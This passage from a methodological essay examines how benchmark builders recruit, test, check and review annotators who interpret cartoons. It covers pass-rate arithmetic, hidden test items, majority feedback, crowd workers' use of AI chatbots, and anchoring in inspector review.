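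Without such protection, annotators have good reason to hide what they think. Munir and colleagues describe workers in poorer countries, threatened with non-payment, who suppress their own cultural knowledge and guess what the requester wants. If the requester seems to like uplifting messages, for example, the safe label for the two children is "keep learning".

### Who decides what the image means

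Steady pay doesn't stop annotators from guessing what the client wants. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on observations at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. The Buenos Aires staff had steady salaries, though at only $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum, and they still tried to work out what the client would like.

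In one project there, a potential client asked the team to count vehicles at a petrol station and to invent the categories themselves. The team members were uneasy about so much freedom. They argued over whether an SUV was a car, and a quality analyst explained that they tried to imagine what the client would value most. A reviewer recalled being certain of her interpretation on an earlier job until the client rejected it. She then decided that she "had been wrong all along". Annotators with doubts asked a team leader, who could ask the quality department, which could ask the client.

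A client asked annotators in Sofia to label the sex, age group and ethnicity of people in photographs, using a list of seven ethnicities that included "Caucasian", "Latino" and "Korean". The annotators had no doubts about the project, though there was reason to have some. They found the labelling easy, and the one who managed the project remembered no questions from the team. The company's founder said that when in doubt they usually obeyed the client, whose interpretation was "usually the one that makes sense". Annotators may therefore ask no questions because they have accepted the client's categories, so a lack of questions is weak evidence that the categories fit the pictures.

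Miceli and colleagues studied companies that label objects and faces for paying clients. Academic projects may be less hierarchical, but a researcher who recruits, pays and corrects annotators is in much the same position as a client. Annotators also have far more room to defer to the researcher when they interpret cartoons than when they label cars. Suppose an annotator asks whether the two children stand for perseverance or injustice, and the project leader answers "perseverance". Every annotator who hears that answer will probably apply it to this cartoon and to other drawings of poor children. They will then agree with one another, although only one person has interpreted the cartoon. CII-Bench's trial round carries less of this risk because each annotator had to choose an interpretation before the discussion.

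## Qualification tests and checks during the work

Unlike a recruitment filter, a qualification test measures how candidates label. It is good at keeping out people who haven't read the instructions. It is much less certain that the test also finds people who interpret images well, and some workers now get their answers from AI models.

### What candidates have to do

Dalmia, Liu and Chang (2016), in *Columbia MVSO Image Sentiment Dataset*, used one of the shortest tests. MTurk workers had to get two of three questions right to qualify. They then rated the sentiment of 11,733 pictures from Flickr, each shown with its title and description. Workers chose one of five ratings from very negative to very positive, or answered that the picture and the text conveyed contrasting sentiments.

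Dalmia and colleagues chose questions that required both reading the text and looking at the picture. A candidate who skipped the text would probably fail, and the same shortcut would spoil the real ratings. A similar question about the two-children cartoon could ask why it is odd that the second child says "Here". Someone who had read the words but missed the window would not know.

For NORMVIZ, the benchmark on local customs, Yerukola and colleagues tested candidates on five unambiguous pairs of images with known labels and required at least four correct pairs. A pair counted only if the candidate labelled both images correctly. A candidate who called every unusual gift offensive would be right about the plate with four fish but wrong about the plate with three, and would get no credit for the pair. Someone guessing at random among the three labels would get a pair right one time in nine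 and pass the test about once in 1,400 attempts.

*DOCCI* (Onoe, Rane and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of about 15,000 photographs with English descriptions averaging 136 words. The team gave candidate annotators written guidelines and training sessions, then had each describe ten images. They scored the descriptions for quality and admitted candidates who got at least 4 out of 5. Those who scored lower could try again, but three failures ruled them out.

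This is the closest of these tests to the work of DEEPEVAL's annotators, who also wrote their labels. It takes far more effort to mark than a few multiple-choice answers, since ten descriptions of that length come to more than 1,300 words per attempt. The marker also needs to know what a good answer looks like. Onoe and colleagues checked the finished descriptions for false and missing details, which a marker can find by comparing the text with the photograph. It is harder to prove that a reading of a cartoon is false, and there is no complete list of what a cartoon's meaning should include.

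### How often luck decides

A short test often gives the wrong result by chance. If passing requires at least four correct answers out of five, a candidate who labels 60% of items correctly passes about 34% of the time. The chance of exactly four correct answers is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 26%, because the one mistake can fall on any of the five items, and the chance of five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A candidate who labels 90% of items correctly passes about 92% of the time.

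The same calculation works for other pass marks. It assumes that the items are equally hard and that a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely.

| Pass mark | Chance of passing if right 60% of the time | Chance of passing if right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 3 | 65% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 92% |
| 8 of 10 | 17% | 93% |
| 4 of 5, with three independent tries | 71% | Over 99% |
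| 4 of 5 pairs, with both images right in each pair | 6% | 76% |

Going from five items to ten halves the weaker candidate's chance of passing without lowering the stronger candidate's. The rule about pairs is harder on everyone, because a person who gets 90% of single images right gets both images right in only 81% of pairs. Losing a quarter of the good candidates may be acceptable to a builder who has plenty, but it could be a problem for one who needs 13 Kenyan annotators.

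The makeup of the annotator pool should matter most to dataset builders. If equal numbers of weaker and stronger candidates apply, 27% of those who pass the 4-of-5 test on a single try are weaker candidates. Requiring 8 of 10 lowers that share to 15%. Allowing three tries at 4 of 5 raises it to 41%, which loses most of the reduction from the 50% who applied.

The calculation behind that last figure applies when people retake the test with the same ability and better luck. It isn't an estimate for DOCCI, whose candidates wrote ten full descriptions. A marker can learn much more from these than from five clicks, and the candidates may have improved between attempts, in which case the retakes were a form of training.

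### Do tests lead to better labels?

Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, ran an experiment on ways to get good labels from MTurk workers. They tried 34 combinations of task and method, with 40 workers in each. Every worker labelled 50 items, for a total of 68,000 annotations.

The workers' four tasks were to estimate how many people were in a photograph, rate how positive or negative a tweet was, pick the word that didn't belong in a list, and judge how credible a tweet about a news event was. Each task had five possible answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Other workers had rated the photograph task easiest and the credibility task hardest, though they rated even that one only moderately difficult.

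The first experiment covered the three easier tasks and compared five ways of choosing workers:

- no selection at all
- a reputation filter, which required at least 100 completed tasks and 95% approval
- a screening test, in which candidates had to answer four of five questions about a difficult passage of English
- training in the task with worked examples, after which candidates had to label eight of ten items correctly
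- both the screening test and the training

For each of these, one group of workers got the ordinary payment and another could double it by giving the answer that most of the others gave.

Screening and training both improved accuracy, and worked better than the reputation filter. On the harder tasks, accuracy was 55% to 80% for unselected workers and 65% to 90% for those who were screened or trained. The bonus made little difference except in the simplest conditions. This helps builders on a small budget, because they pay for a test once per worker but for a bonus on every item.

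However, much of the improvement on one task, counting people in photographs, was in agreement between workers. Mitra and colleagues scored each answer against the crowd's most common answer and again against an expert's answer or a known one. For each scoring method, they calculated a chi-squared statistic, which grows as the differences between groups get larger than chance would produce. It was 346 when the photograph answers were scored against the crowd's and only 47 when they were scored against the true number of people, with 20,000 annotations in both cases. So the groups differed much more in how often they agreed with other workers than in how often they were right. For the emotion in tweets, the two figures were much closer, at 185 and 161.

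The second experiment used only the credibility task, and every worker in it had passed both the screening and the training. It compared four ways of organising or rewarding the work:

- a bonus for matching the majority
- a bonus under the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scheme in which workers also predict what others will say and earn more for answers that turn out surprisingly common
- a bonus for giving the answer and reason that other workers found most plausible
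- no bonus, with workers choosing the best of the answers and reasons that earlier workers had given

Workers with the majority bonus agreed with the crowd most often, which is slightly circular because they were paid to match it. Those under the Truth Serum agreed with it least often. When Mitra and colleagues compared the answers with those of three librarians who served as experts, they found no significant difference between the four groups.

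Mitra and colleagues conclude that choosing and training people works better than elaborate procedures such as the Truth Serum. The second experiment can't support this on its own, because it had no group that used the Truth Serum without screening and training. The first experiment gives better support for testing workers, but none of its tasks involved interpreting an image. Counting a crowd in a photograph, for example, is very different from working out what a cartoon means.

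### Workers who agree and may still be wrong

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022), by a different team from CII-Bench, used a strict qualification test to look for MTurk workers who could judge summaries of documents. The researchers started with 200 Americans who each had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

Candidates studied definitions and examples and explained the task in their own words. They then judged one summary of each of three documents on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was grammatical or contained only information from the document. Their answers could differ from the researchers' own ratings only once. The last document also contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

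Despite their near-perfect records, 62 of the 200 failed the attention check. Only 26 passed the whole test. They went on to an endurance task of about an hour, in which they rated 40 summaries, and 12 finished it. Finding those 12 cost $514, or about $43 each.

If all three documents counted towards the result, candidates needed at least 17 matches out of 18. Someone who agreed with the researchers 90% of the time would have only a 45% chance of passing such a test. The 174 people who failed may therefore include a fair number of competent ones.

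Workers who passed the test agreed with each other much more than workers who hadn't taken it. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement on a new task with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Eight of the 12 workers who passed completed the task, and their alpha was 0.534. Alpha was 0.080 for 276 workers who met the same reputation requirements but hadn't taken the test. Eight workers from a recruitment platform that charges more for vetted workers reached 0.513, so the test produced about the same agreement as a commercial service for slightly less money.

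The selected workers weren't demonstrably more correct. On 50 sampled questions, the correlation between their scores and those of experts was 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The uncertainty range was very wide, from −0.61 to 0.65, so this doesn't show that the workers were bad either. A test marked against the researchers' own ratings had produced a group with strong agreement, but the results didn't establish whether the group was right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a separate check for correctness.

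That check would be very hard to add when labelling cartoons. Experts can settle whether a summary left out the main point by rereading the document, but if experts on political cartoons disagree about the two children, they have no further source to consult.

### Testing people on ambiguous images

Builders tend to write qualification tests from clear-cut items, as Yerukola and colleagues did. This makes rejection fair, because a candidate who fails an unambiguous item has made a mistake. But such a test leaves out the images for which the choice of annotator matters most, such as a cartoon whose point depends on irony or on an event from 2020. Many people can read the instructions, pay attention and recognise an obvious case, which is all the test shows, and still be poor at interpreting these images.

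If ambiguous images are added to the test as a remedy, somebody has to decide which answer passes. Suppose the project leader builds a test from five cartoons like the one of the two children, each of which could reasonably be read as encouragement or as protest, and marks "encouragement" correct every time. Half of the candidates choose encouragement 80% of the time, and the other half, who tend to see protest, choose it only 30% of the time. With a pass mark of four, 74% of the first half pass and 3% of the second. Among those admitted, people who tend to read the cartoons as the project leader does therefore outnumber the others by 24 to 1.

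These annotators will then agree closely with each other. An outsider who saw their agreement figure would probably conclude that the cartoons had clear meanings.

A test could avoid this by marking how well candidates support a reading, rather than which reading they choose. For the two children, "protest, because only one child has a screen and the other has to stand outside" would pass, and so would "encouragement, because the child keeps studying without a desk". "Friendship, because they say the same thing" would fail, since nothing else in the drawing suggests that the children are friends. A test could also ask for two readings of the same picture, to show whether a candidate can see more than one. Both kinds of test need a marker who can recognise a good argument for a reading they don't share. Such marking is harder than checking boxes, but DOCCI's team marked ten long texts per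 attempt, so the workload is manageable.

An ambiguous-looking cartoon would also have a defensible answer if the artist had explained it. A test made from such cartoons would suit a benchmark whose standard is the artist's intention better than it would suit DEEPEVAL, whose standard is agreement among viewers.

### Hidden items and timing

Annotators who pass a qualification test can still do careless work. Every NORMVIZ annotator had passed one, but Yerukola and colleagues had to remove spam. They kept 21,743 annotations. If all 8,456 candidate pairs received the planned three annotations, they started with about 25,400 and discarded about one in seven. Some pairs may have received fewer, in which case they discarded a smaller share.

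Projects usually check annotators' accuracy during the work by mixing in items with known answers, without telling annotators which ones they are. This works well when each person labels hundreds of items. If one item in ten is a hidden check, someone who labels 780 images meets 78 of them, which is enough to clearly distinguish an annotator who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 90%.

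Hidden test items work badly for a project like DEEPEVAL, where each annotator wrote labels for 38 or 39 cartoons on average. If about one in ten were a hidden test item, each annotator would see about four. If the builder allowed one mistake, an annotator who was right only 60% of the time would still pass 48% of the time. Somebody would also have to mark the free-text answers by hand.

Hidden items have the same weakness as test items. Clear-cut ones are useful for catching people who have stopped looking at the images, but ambiguous ones repeatedly penalise annotators who hold the less popular reading, until those annotators leave or learn to give the expected answer.

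Timing is easier to check, since most labelling software records it. During the endurance task, Zhang and colleagues noticed that one worker agreed with hardly anyone. They found in the logs that this person usually submitted ratings before a typical reader could have finished the article. Removing that worker raised the group's alpha from 0.396 to 0.454.

A similar filter barely helped among the 276 untested workers, however. Zhang and colleagues kept only the 25 who had taken longer than the expected reading time and completed at least three tasks, but agreement was about as low as before. A slow worker may be reading carefully, or may have opened the task and left it. The filter would be even weaker for cartoons, which have no standard viewing time, since an experienced reader may understand a drawing in three seconds.

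Zhang and colleagues also tried a program that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers and drops workers who fall below a threshold. With a strict threshold, alpha reached 0.754, higher than for the workers who had passed the test, but only 7.6% of the workers remained and 12 of the 30 tasks had no answers left. Removing enough of the people who disagree can produce high agreement in almost any group.

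DOCCI's team reread the shortest tenth of the descriptions, reasoning that a short description had probably left something out, and sent inadequate ones back for rewriting. They also used an AI model to flag details that didn't seem to match the photograph. Length is a poorer guide to completeness when annotators write what an image means, since "every child has the right to learn" is short and may well be complete.

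### Telling workers where they differ from the majority

Feedback can improve the work of annotators who have passed a test. DOCCI's annotators worked on batches of up to 200 images and got comments every day, so misunderstandings rarely had time to spread. The man who took most of the photographs also wrote notes on many of them. In some he supplied facts, such as that the marks in a picture were dinosaur tracks. In others he explained what he had found interesting, so that the description would reflect why he had taken the picture. This is reasonable for DOCCI because the photographer was on the team and could explain his intentions. Builders of cartoon datasets would have to write to the artists to do the same.

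*IRFL* (Yosef, Bitton and Shahaf, 2023) used the other workers in place of such an authority. The dataset pairs idioms with images. For "touch wood", which people say to avert bad luck, five MTurk workers decided whether each picture showed the figurative meaning, the literal one, both, only an object from the phrase, or nothing relevant. A photograph of someone touching wood with their fingers crossed counts as both. Workers first passed a qualification test and could practise on an interactive training site.

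The work came in batches of about 60 idioms. After each batch, every worker got a personal page with their rate of agreement for each category and some examples where they had disagreed with most of the others. One page shows 79% agreement overall, but only 54.5% for pictures in the "both" category. The word "correctly" is in quotation marks on the page and is defined there as agreeing with a majority of at least three. Workers' agreement rates also appeared on a leaderboard.

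Some of this feedback is useful. The line between "literal" and "only some object from the phrase" is a convention that Yosef and colleagues invented, so a worker who draws it in the wrong place needs to know. But a worker who sees the figurative meaning in a picture where four others don't may have misread it, or may have noticed something the others missed. The page shows the same message in both cases, and a leaderboard gives workers another reason to move towards the majority.

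This feedback could raise agreement without improving anyone's understanding. To take invented numbers, suppose 60% of annotators see encouragement in the two-children cartoon and similar drawings, and 40% see protest. Two annotators picked at random then agree 52% of the time. If feedback persuades half of the minority to give the majority's answer, the split becomes 80 to 20 and agreement rises to 68%, though annotators have learned only what other people say about the drawings.

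Yosef and colleagues don't compare their workers with a group that received no feedback, so the size of any such effect in IRFL is unknown. It is probably smaller than in this example, because an idiom, unlike a political cartoon, has a dictionary definition that limits what a picture of it can mean. For cartoons, it would be safer to give feedback only on broken rules, such as describing the scene instead of interpreting it, and not on which interpretation a worker chooses.

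### How many workers answer with AI

All of these checks depend on the person who passed the test being the one who does the work. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in those from after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to complete parts of the survey.

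Participants' use of AI varies greatly by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025, accepting only Americans with approval rates above 98%. They suspected AI use by participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted into every written answer, or admitted using AI. On Prolific, 8% of participants met these criteria, compared with 83.7% on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that they were working together.

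Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Both groups had passed the approval filter, so it evidently gave no protection.

Other estimates cover only AI agents that complete a whole survey by themselves. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) argues that agents' ability to do this doesn't show that many people use them. According to a summary in *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026), the study estimated that agents produced under 1% of about 4,800 responses across 12 platforms, with MTurk again the exception at about 16%. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two of the study's authors work for Prolific, but that an outside researcher it consulted called the analysis "rigorous".

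*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) gives much higher figures. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to detect AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Differences in tests or platforms could explain part of the gap between the two studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), some of whom have ties to Prolific, argue that alarming articles about AI responding confuse several distinct risks. They are probably right. A person who pastes a cartoon into a chatbot and copies the answer is a different problem from a program that runs by itself, and seems the more likely of the two in image labelling at present.

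In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes a global trade in survey-taking, in which apparent bots often turn out to be people abroad who speak little English. These people now have a good reason to use a chatbot, because it gives them fluent English and a plausible reading of a cartoon about a country they have never visited.

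### What AI answers would do to an answer key

An AI-written answer can do more damage in an answer key than in a survey, where it means one person's opinion is missing. If an annotator copied the meaning of the two-children cartoon from a chatbot, a model tested against that key would be scored as correct for matching another model's answer, possibly that of an older version of itself.

Annotators' use of AI could also make the labels look better. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers to a question about data had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, and covered more themes. The suspected AI answers were also more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.535, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.347 among the rest. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan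 Turing. Only one of the other participants named a scientist.

Annotators who secretly use similar chatbots would tend to agree, and a builder would mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The chatbots' long, polished answers would also easily meet a minimum length like DEEPEVAL's. In M3R-Bench, the models' influence was at least visible, because Jiang and colleagues deliberately showed annotators the models' proposals.

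### Whether screening still catches it

Ordinary checks catch some AI users, partly by accident. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question on whether participants had understood the survey. Three leading chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people use AI for the written answers and click through the rest without reading. At those rates, a test that required four correct answers to five similar questions would admit about 48% of suspected AI users and 93% of everyone else, though a candidate who gave every question to a chatbot would pass easily.

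Fast completion is a poor sign of AI use. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen AI answers named unusually fast completion as one of the signs. But the suspected AI users in the drone survey took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for the rest, although the difference could be chance. Copying questions into another window takes time, so a filter that removes the fastest workers would miss these people.

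Blocking copy and paste has mixed results. When Xu and Malkin did this on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, down from 83.7%. However, 29.4% of the responses were now worthless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, so people who stopped using a chatbot didn't necessarily put thought into their own answers. On Prolific, asking participants not to use AI reduced suspected use from four people in 50 to none, though this could easily be chance.

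Software that detects AI-written text only partly solves the problem. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors did fairly well on answers that a model had written from scratch, less well on human answers that a model had polished, and little better than chance when an AI agent imitated a particular person throughout a survey. Analysing all of a respondent's answers together helped, but this method still missed most of the agents when the researchers kept false accusations rare. Each annotator usually writes many labels, so a builder would have enough text to use it.

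Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine AI agents on a survey with many different checks. No single check reliably caught all of them, and written answers distinguished agents from people best. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* goes further and concludes that agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks. Careful, coherent answers used to be good evidence of a careful person but are now much weaker evidence.

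A test can still keep out AI users if current models fail it. The best model that Yerukola and colleagues tried, Gemini 3.0 Flash, labelled both images correctly in 25.3% of NORMVIZ pairs. A candidate who copied its answers would pass the 4-of-5 test only about 2% of the time if the test pairs were as hard as the rest. The test pairs were probably easier, because the team chose unambiguous ones, and stronger models have since come out. A builder who relies on this has to check regularly that new models still fail the test.

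When annotators pick from a list, there is no writing style to check for signs of AI use. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing workers' choices with each other and with labels from AI models. Two workers are probably both looking at the items if they agree even where the models give a different answer. Agreement only where the models would have given the same answer is little evidence of that.

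With cartoons, this method could misjudge an honest annotator who gives the obvious readings, because models tend to give them too. A short conversation with the annotator would be fairer. Someone who interpreted the two children on their own can usually say what in the drawing led to their reading, and a team of 26 annotators is small enough for such conversations.

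## Inspector review

An annotator who can explain every word of a label may still have misread the cartoon, so most projects have a second person check it. That person can judge the label, rewrite it, or write a new one without seeing the first. These checks take different amounts of work and provide very different evidence about what the image means.

### Why one person writes and another judges

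Free-text meanings can't be put to a vote, because five annotators would write five different texts for the two-children cartoon. For open-ended tasks like this, Baba and Kashima (2013, *Statistical Quality Estimation for General Crowdsourcing Tasks*) have some workers produce answers and others grade them, so the builder has numerical grades to combine. DEEPEVAL's keep-or-drop votes are a very simple version of this method.

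Judging should also be quicker than writing, since an inspector only has to read a meaning, which averages 37 words, rather than compose it. A second person may notice what the first one missed, because an annotator who overlooked the window in the drawing will probably overlook it again when rereading the label. This assumption is plausible, but DEEPEVAL did not test it.

A good annotator isn't necessarily a good inspector. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) used data from a scientific conference to test whether people who wrote good papers were also good reviewers. Giving their reviews more weight did not improve the estimates of other papers' quality. Past reviewing was a better guide, because people who had reviewed one sample of papers well also did better on papers outside it. A builder should therefore choose inspectors by testing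 them on inspection, for example by asking them to check ten labels, four of which have known faults. DEEPEVAL instead let applicants choose their own role.

### Three ways to check a label

In a review, an inspector sees the cartoon of two children with the label "keep learning" and accepts or rejects the label. In double annotation, which CII-Bench uses, two people label the cartoon independently and an adjudicator resolves any differences. In successive revision, each person may change the previous person's text, as on Wikipedia.

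*Quality Control Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing* (Hansen et al., 2013) compared review with double annotation at FamilySearch, a genealogy organisation whose volunteers transcribe historical records. Review was significantly more efficient than having two people transcribe separately and a third arbitrate, but it was less accurate for certain fields.

DEEPEVAL may not have gained that efficiency, because it used two inspectors for each label. If inspecting a label took half as long as writing one, for example, two inspectors would cost as much as a second annotator. For the same money, the builders could then have collected two independent meanings for every cartoon, though somebody would still have had to compare them.

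It would also be hard to measure how much review reduces the accuracy of cartoon labels. A historical record contains a particular name, so researchers can count how often each method gets it wrong. A cartoon project has no truth set, or collection of answers known to be correct. Its builder can measure how much time review saves and how often inspected labels differ from independent ones, but can't tell which of two differing labels is wrong. Review could therefore make a cartoon dataset much less accurate without anyone noticing. The closest substitute for a truth set would be a few hundred cartoons whose artists had explained them.

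### What the two-inspector rule lets through

DEEPEVAL drops a label only if both inspectors reject it. Its builders don't report how many labels the inspectors rejected, so suppose each inspector rejects a share q of the labels and their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is k.

If the two inspectors each reject a share q of the labels and vote independently, they split on 2q(1 − q) of them. Kappa (k) is the proportion by which actual disagreement falls below that level, so the actual share of split votes is 2q(1 − q)(1 − k). The first inspector casts the rejection in half of these splits. Subtracting that half from q leaves the share of labels that both inspectors reject, q² + kq(1 − q).

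If q is 10% and k is 0.70, which is close to DEEPEVAL's reported figure, both inspectors reject 7.3% of labels and exactly one rejects another 5.4%. The labels that only one inspector rejects stay in the dataset and make up 5.8% of the surviving labels, or about 58 of the 1,001 finished entries.

| Share each inspector rejects (assumed) | Both reject, so the label is dropped | One rejects, and the label stays | Dropped if one rejection were enough | Finished entries with a vote against them |
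| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 12 |
| 10% | 7.3% | 5.4% | 12.7% | 58 |
| 20% | 15.2% | 9.6% | 24.8% | 113 |
| 30% | 23.7% | 12.6% | 36.3% | 165 |

The table uses k = 0.70 throughout, but DEEPEVAL's kappa may not describe these votes. If k were 0.40, a 10% rejection rate would leave about 113 entries with a vote against them instead of 58.

Cost is a poor reason for keeping labels with split votes. At a 10% rejection rate, sending labels back after a single rejection would add about 54 cartoons to those being redone. At the $2 a label estimated earlier, rewriting these labels would cost a little over $100.

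Whether the stricter rule is better depends on why inspectors reject labels. Suppose they are looking for careless work, and each independently catches 80% of careless labels and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. DEEPEVAL's rule then removes 64% of the careless labels and almost none of the good ones. The stricter rule, under which one rejection is enough, removes 96% of the careless labels and about 10% of the good ones. In that case the stricter rule is better, because somebody can write a new label to replace a good one that was dropped.

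Suppose inspectors reject any reading they don't share, and 60% of people see encouragement in a cartoon while 40% see protest. Under DEEPEVAL's rule, a label that says "encouragement" fails 16% of the time and one that says "protest" fails 36% of the time. If one rejection were enough to fail a label, these figures would be 64% and 84%. After two rounds, DEEPEVAL's rule would keep about 94% of such cartoons and the stricter rule about 48%. DEEPEVAL's rule therefore removes less careless work but keeps many more of the cartoons that people read in different ways.

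Builders could keep the lenient rule, ask inspectors to give a reason for each rejection, and publish the votes. Anyone who wanted a stricter dataset could then leave out the entries that an inspector voted to reject.

Hu, Misra and van der Maaten (2019), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)*, used a much stricter rule. Each item in their dataset has two similar photographs and a caption that should fit only one of them. Two annotators saw the photographs and caption without knowing which photograph was intended. They could answer that the caption described the first, the second, both or neither, and an item stayed only if both annotators picked the intended photograph. Even so, about 95% of the original photographs had at least one usable item. Captions for photographs are much easier to agree on than the meanings of cartoons, so a cartoon project would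 probably lose far more of its images.

The method would still suit cartoons, because an inspector can't approve a label without looking at the picture. An inspector could read the meaning written for the two-children cartoon, look at that cartoon and another about schools, and choose the one that the meaning describes. A label as vague as "education matters" would fail because it fits both. The method couldn't be used to choose between encouragement and protest, since both readings clearly belong to the same drawing.

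### Improving someone else's text

Successive revision doesn't require anyone to reject anything. *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) tested it on factual descriptions of 30 images. For each image, six MTurk workers wrote one after another, each starting from the best description so far. Another six wrote separately, each starting with an empty box. In both versions, workers chose the best description by comparing two at a time, with five votes per comparison. Ten workers then rated each winning description from 1 to 10.

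The revised descriptions averaged 7.9 and the separate ones 7.4, a small difference but probably not due to chance. The revised descriptions were longer, at 336 characters compared with 241, and their advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for length. Revision didn't save time either. Workers spent an average of 211 seconds whether they were improving a text or starting one, and 17% of those who received a text seem to have ignored it and started again.

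Extra length is much more useful in a factual description, where it leaves room for more facts, than in a statement of what an image means. For example, the second sentence of the two-children label adds advice that some viewers wouldn't see in the drawing.

A second experiment by Little and colleagues is closer to interpretation. Workers tried to read passages so blurred that some words were illegible without context. Sixteen people worked on each passage in sequence, with the previous guesses filled in, and another sixteen worked separately. Average word accuracy was 65% for the sequences and 62% for the separate workers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

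In one sequence, the passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house", but by the eighth worker the text had become an offer of help that began "Please do ask". The wrong words made enough sense together that the next eight workers mostly kept them and filled in the gaps. Only 30% of the words in the final version were right, though several people working alone had read almost the whole passage. A mistaken reading of a cartoon can be just as coherent. Someone who receives the reading "keep learning" can improve the grammar and add the screen and the tattered clothes without correcting the mistake.

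Seeing earlier answers also reduced variety. When workers invented names for an online chat company, the first person in the sequence used the word "chat" in all five suggestions, and so did the next two. Their counterparts who worked separately used it in three of 15 names. Revision is the wrong method for finding out whether a cartoon has more than one reading, because it tends to hide the second.

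Good evidence also supports letting people see earlier work. In *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment on Zooniverse, where volunteers help with research. The volunteers transcribed handwritten letters by American opponents of slavery. Some worked separately, while others could open earlier transcriptions of each line and submit them with or without changes. An expert had also transcribed 19 of the pages. The transcriptions made with earlier work visible were closer to the expert's text than the separate ones on 14 of those pages, further away on four and equally close on one.

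Volunteers who opened earlier transcriptions submitted one unchanged about 80% of the time. The comparison with the expert suggests that most of the lines they accepted were right, so the high rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. The experiment slightly favoured showing volunteers earlier work, because visitors who hadn't logged in all went to the separate version and the software that merged the separate transcriptions failed on some pages. However, the result held when Blickhan and colleagues left out the three pages with the largest differences.

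The two transcription experiments probably had different results because of what workers could check. A volunteer who sees a wrong word above clear handwriting can compare the two and correct it, but has little reason to doubt a sensible transcription of a blurred passage. In the cartoon, the window and the screen are as easy to check as clear handwriting, but the interpretation of the window as a message about schools is harder to check, like the blurred text.

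### Accepting a reading and arriving at it

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer already seen. An inspector who sees "keep learning" under the cartoon of two children may find it reasonable and vote to keep it without forming their own reading. A second annotator who writes "keep learning" without seeing the label could have written almost anything else, so the match is much stronger evidence for the label than the inspector's vote.

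An invented example shows how much stronger the evidence from an independent match can be than the evidence from an inspector's acceptance. Suppose inspectors accept a label 95% of the time when it gives the reading most viewers share, and 70% of the time when it gives a plausible reading that few viewers would reach. One acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of the shared reading by 95/70, or about 1.4. Suppose also that an independent annotator would write the shared reading 60% of the time and that particular rare reading 10% of the time. A match between the annotator's reading and the label then multiplies the odds by 6. Starting from even odds, one acceptance raises the probability that the label gives the shared reading to 58%, two raise it to 65%, and one independent match raises it to 86%.

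Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested whether trained people accept answers that they wouldn't have given. Five MIT students, with two months of training and five months of experience, annotated the grammar of 360 sentences, marking each word's class, the word it depended on and the type of relation. For each sentence, one student annotated from scratch, a second corrected that work, and two others each corrected the output of a different program. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced what they were correcting.

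This gave three answer keys for the same sentences. Both programs got about 82% of the words right against the key that people had written and corrected, counting a word only if its link and the type of relation were both correct. Each program scored higher against the key made by correcting its own output, one at 89% and the other at 88%. The programs' answers were the same each time, so the higher scores came from reviewers letting through errors or choices they wouldn't have made themselves.

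The fifth student compared the keys wherever they differed, without knowing where each answer came from, and preferred the human key in 57% to 64% of cases. That rose to 74% to 85% where a reviewer had approved an answer that only one of the programs had given. Where both programs had given the same answer, the student had little preference. So the reviewers' main failure was accepting mistakes peculiar to the program they were checking.

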